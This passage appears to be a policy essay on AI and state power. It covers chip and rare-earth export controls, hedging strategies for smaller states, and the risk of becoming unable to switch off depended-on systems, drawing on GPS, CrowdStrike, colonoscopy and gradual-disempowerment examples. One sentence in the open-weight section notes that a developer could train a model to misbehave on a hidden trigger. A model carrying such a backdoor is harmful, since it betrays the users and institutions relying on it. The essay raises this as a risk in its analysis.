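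Supporters of the controls are more worried about what China would do with better chips. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress that selling China the best AI chips would be like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites a Chinese military request for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" systems. The request is good evidence that China's military wants AI, but weaker evidence that chip controls keep AI away from it, because DeepSeek already publishes its models.

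The H200 is a better test of how quickly substitutes have appeared. More than three years after the first controls, Chinese companies still couldn't buy an equally good domestic chip in quantity, although Nvidia had announced the H200 in 2023. DeepSeek also reportedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy American chips doesn't prove that Chinese chips are as good, since it may be accepting worse chips now to guarantee Huawei customers. The controls have probably sped up Chinese chipmaking, but they have also given the United States several more years in the lead. Just Security similarly argues that controls on chip-making machines still impose real costs and delays but can't determine who leads in AI.

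Rare earths are easier to replace in principle, because many countries have deposits and the refining methods are well known. The main obstacle is price. In 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, China reportedly held back rare-earth shipments to Japan. Prices soared but soon fell again, and the main American producer, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015. Japan helped to finance Lynas, an Australian producer, and over the next decade or so cut China's share of Japanese rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60. But China still had enough power over supply in 2025 to stop production at Ford.

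Governments may have learned from this that low prices can drive alternative suppliers out of business. From January 2027, for example, procurement rules will bar American defence contractors from using a range of Chinese materials, which guarantees other producers some customers even if China cuts its prices. New sources will still take years to produce much.

AI models are probably the shortest-lived technological chokepoints. Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so banning foreign access to one American model can deny rivals its abilities only briefly. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or just determines who can use it easily.

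Rivals also learn from each other's controls. China's October 2025 rules resembled American ones, and its draft on AI models uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations that the Biden administration used. Asia Society describes the result as a "two-way leverage contest". A state deciding whether to use a chokepoint should therefore weigh the benefits against its rival's likely use of its own.

### What smaller states can do

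States other than the United States and China mostly depend on one or both for advanced AI. They have four main ways to reduce the risk.

| Response | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic capacity | High spending, often on a worse product | Almost every country still needs foreign chips |
| Several suppliers | Duplicate contracts and systems | Suppliers may answer to the same government |
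| Open-weight models | Hardware and engineers to run them | New versions may stop coming |
| Alliances | Less freedom to buy from the ally's rivals | The ally can change its policy |

Many governments are trying to build domestic capacity. An index that Chilukuri co-wrote counts 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Fifty of the projects build language models, and 40 of those disclose their method. Of those 40, 17 started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and four did both, so more than half relied at least partly on someone else's model.

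Almost no country can be completely self-sufficient. One advanced chip factory can cost $20 billion and would still need foreign machines. That sum is as much as the country in the worked example should pay for more than 12 years of full insurance. The Bennett School recommends that a country first identify the most exposed parts of its AI supply, and that it use public procurement to give domestic firms customers. It praises Vietnam for combining a strong domestic firm, FPT, with foreign partnerships and research on local-language models. Britain has invested in computing power and research but has not got public bodies to commit to using the results.

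Buying from several suppliers helps less if they can't replace each other. Suppose the country in the example switches from one large supplier to two that provide 40 per cent each. A cut-off by either would cost $16 billion instead of $32 billion, so each supplier has less bargaining power over the country. But if each has a 5 per cent chance of stopping each year, the expected loss is still 2 × 0.05 × 16, or $1.6 billion a year. To reduce the expected loss, the country needs suppliers that can expand quickly. If each could replace the other within six months, a cut-off would cost $4 billion and the expected loss would fall to $0.4 billion a year.

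The suppliers should also be independent of each other. Ethiopia relied heavily on the Chinese company ZTE for its telephone network. Lawfare notes that it took years to bring in a second supplier, Huawei, which is also Chinese. Ethiopia could then bargain harder over prices, but it had little extra protection against a decision by the Chinese government.

Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against a sudden cut-off. The Hindustan Times article *Let's make China work for us, securely* argues that an Indian bank may be more independent with an open-weight Chinese model on Indian hardware than with a closed American one, because nobody can remotely switch off the model or see the bank's data. The article concedes that a developer could train a model to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, though closed models carry the same risk.

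Running the best open models takes a lot of hardware. New laptops can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Even if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. A country that chooses Kimi K3 to avoid American models may therefore still need American chips. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe would swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically.

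Allies can offer more advanced technology than most states could build on their own. In April 2026 the United States opened applications for its American AI Exports Program, which supports companies that sell foreign partners a complete package of AI technology. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the programme's success may depend on whether it meets buyers' demands for sovereignty. A more complete package is harder to replace, so the buyer gets better technology but gives the United States more leverage. The paper also reports that many countries are already hedging against the possibility that Washington will restrict access or use their dependence against them.

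An alliance is safer for a country whose ally also needs something from it. The Netherlands depends on American AI, but American chip companies depend on ASML's machines, so Washington has a reason to keep supplying the Dutch. In Hirschman's terms, that trade is much less lopsided than Bulgaria's with Germany. A country that only buys has to rely on its ally's goodwill, and goodwill did not stop Washington from cutting off its closest partners along with everyone else in June 2026.

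## Dependence on systems that a country can no longer do without

A country that built its own AI models and chips would have little to fear from a foreign cut-off, but it might still be unable to switch the models off because its banks, hospitals and armed forces could no longer work without them. The United States is already in this position with the Global Positioning System (GPS). It owns and runs the satellites, but phone networks, power grids and stock exchanges use their signals to keep time, and ships, aircraft and tractors use them to navigate.

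Dependence on a system weakens a country's operational control over it, because even a reliable off switch is of little use if shutting the system down would do the country too much harm.

### How a country loses the option to stop

A country usually becomes dependent on a technology in four steps. It adopts the technology and gains an advantage. Its rivals adopt it too, and the advantage disappears. The older skills and equipment decay because nobody wants to pay to maintain them. When a serious fault appears, giving up the technology would be worse than living with the fault.

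Suppose that two states, A and B, each produce 100 units a year and that a new system adds 10 to each state's output. Later, a fault in A's version reduces its output by 15 units a year. Without the system, A could produce 100 if it had kept its old skills, but only 70 if it had lost them.

| What happens | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A adopts the system | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| B adopts it too | 110 | 110 | 0 |
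| The fault appears and A keeps the system | 95 | 110 | −15 |
| A switches it off with its old skills intact | 100 | 110 | −10 |
| A switches it off after losing its skills | 70 | 110 | −40 |

A does better to switch the system off if its workers still have their skills, but to put up with the fault if they have lost them. In the second case, A could still switch the system off and retrain its workers, but if retraining raised its output by 5 a year, it would take 21 years to make up for what it lost by switching off. Few governments would wait that long, which helps explain Danzig's warning that control is hard to restore once people depend on a technology.

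Skills may start to decay before the technology arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that firms have less reason to train people for work they expect AI to take over, and people have less reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled workers gives firms another reason to adopt AI.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but many of those that crashed belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair most of the machines that had already crashed one by one. The insurance firm Parametrix put the losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent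 of that.

Companies that used the same CrowdStrike software suffered very different losses. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software couldn't catch up, and put the cost at $500 million. American Airlines recovered much faster. Some airlines in India wrote boarding passes by hand. These differences are a good reason to invest in resilience, as Jackson recommends for AI. Few Chinese organisations used CrowdStrike, so the losses fell mainly on the United States and its partners, but they were far too small to affect the balance of power.

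Most customers stayed with CrowdStrike. In the following months it reported a gross retention rate of about 97 per cent, meaning that customers who left altogether had provided only about 3 per cent of its recurring subscription revenue. This is the result to expect if leaving is harder than tolerating a fault, but it's weak evidence. The rate doesn't reflect spending cuts by customers who stayed. Some customers had long contracts, and others may have reasonably judged that one bad update was no reason to change their defences.

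### Satellite navigation

In a 2019 study for the US government, the research institute RTI International estimated that losing GPS would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day. The Coast Guard had switched off a possible fallback, a network of ground-based radio transmitters called Loran-C, in 2010. The Obama administration expected the shutdown to save $190 million over five years.

If a Loran-C network could prevent half the loss from a GPS outage, it would be worth $38 million a year even if it were needed for only one day every 13 years. The true cost would have been higher, because Loran-C was much less accurate than GPS and would have needed an upgrade, and users would have had to buy receivers. China kept a similar network and has been extending it. If a war disabled both American and Chinese satellites, China might therefore lose less.

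The US Navy let a human skill lapse as well. In the late 1990s, the Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. It brought the subject back in 2015 because of worries about jamming and cyberattacks. Restoring it was fairly easy, since the method is centuries old and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. But a good navigator with a sextant can find a ship's position only to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to guide a missile. Celestial navigation also can't keep a phone network's clocks synchronized.

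Rivals attack satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Russian jamming had cut the hit rate of Ukraine's GPS-guided Excalibur shells from about 70 per cent to 6 per cent within weeks. Ukraine could keep fighting partly because its gunners still had unguided shells and knew how to aim them.

### Doctors who work with AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland carried out without AI. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the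 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months or so afterwards, when they used AI for only some examinations, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and adenomas are less common in younger people, though Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that they didn't report how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas, which could greatly affect how many the doctors found. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, notes that seasonal variation could also explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

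A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they used AI and in 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

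Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill may be temporary. If it is, a country could recover much faster than state A does in the example. However, even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, whereas a generation trained only with AI would have no earlier skill to recover.

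### Handing over decisions without a failure

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar process for AI, the "erosion of control," in which each step seems sensible at the time. AI first writes emails and handles paperwork, and later manages departments and whole supply chains. Companies that insist on human decisions fall behind those that don't. Business becomes so fast and complicated that people need still more AI to keep up. Eventually, switching AI off would be like switching off the power grid, and an army without AI would be no match for one that had it.

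Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to governments. They think states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to listen to voters. Some oil-rich states already have a similar problem, because they can fund themselves without taxing their people. Competition between countries also pushes governments to rely on AI, because a government that kept people in charge of defence or economic planning might fall behind one that handed these tasks to AI.

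People in general could lose their influence over the economy and the state even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked. A government could therefore keep operational control of every system it used and still be unable to change the country's direction.

If this account is right, a state could gain on its rivals by giving up control. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose people have the least influence. Those people might benefit little from their country's advantage. The argument depends on AI becoming better than people at almost everything, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely this outcome is.

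### Whether countries can turn back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes plenty of feedback that speeds up the handover but none that slows it. New technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who smashed textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who struck in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ.

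These are good reasons to doubt that the handover would be smooth, but resistance doesn't always succeed, and the Luddites didn't stop the mechanisation of the textile industry. Jedlička also concedes that societies have often corrected themselves but might not be able to do so with AI.

Governments have sometimes abandoned a technology after adopting it. By 2006 nearly all Dutch municipalities used electronic voting machines, but the country returned to paper ballots within a few years after campaigners showed how easy the machines were to tamper with. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes a much longer reversal in Japan, which used firearms widely in the civil wars of the sixteenth century but made few in the two centuries after 1650. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave them up. Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

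In both cases the old methods still worked and no foreign rival could exploit the change. A technology that brings little benefit is also easy to give up. Zhou's hospital tried AI in colonoscopy for three months and stopped because its doctors found adenomas about as often without it. None of this would be true of an army that relied on AI to match an enemy's speed.

Countries can also give up a technology together. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, including those in most refrigerators. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that didn't join, which made staying out less attractive. Industry was also developing substitutes, but there may be none for AI that runs an economy.

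### What it costs to keep a way out

A country can take several precautions before it becomes dependent.

| Measure | What it preserves | Cost in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback | A way to work without the system | Staff and equipment that mostly sit idle |
| Drills | The skills to use the fallback | Time away from normal work |
| Spare systems of a different design | Service when the main system fails | Buying and maintaining two systems |
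| Limits on delegation | People who understand decisions and can take them back | Slower decisions |

*Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* recommends that the American armed forces keep older stand-alone equipment in service and train troops to navigate and communicate without computers. It attributes their dependence on automated systems to a doctrine that prizes deciding faster than the enemy. An enemy who corrupts shared software could disable many units at once, whereas a soldier who changes sides can do only local damage. The essay acknowledges that these precautions might cost more and that the armed forces will still need automation where speed is critical.

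In the earlier example, suppose A spends 2 a year to maintain its fallback. It then produces 108 in a normal year, 2 less than B. If its system fails for a whole year, it produces 98, compared with 70 without the fallback. The fallback is worth maintaining if the chance of such a failure is more than about 7 per cent a year. But a government that expects the race to end soon may be unwilling to fall even slightly behind, especially if the system has never failed.

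A company has even less reason to pay, because much of the harm from a failure falls on others. A government can solve this problem at home by imposing the same rule on every competitor. American stock exchanges, for example, must halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 per cent before mid-afternoon. They all stop together, so none loses business to another. But no authority can impose such a rule on rival states. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect national limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since the more a limit costs, the more reason companies have to get around it.

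Military rivalry can also make a fallback more valuable, because an enemy will try to make the system fail when it is most needed. A 7 per cent annual risk may seem high in peacetime but low in a war. This gives armies a reason, which most companies lack, to keep old skills. The Navy could bring back celestial navigation cheaply, with a short course and some sextants. Keeping enough people who could run a port or a supply chain without AI would cost far more, and the government would have to pay them even in years when nothing went wrong.
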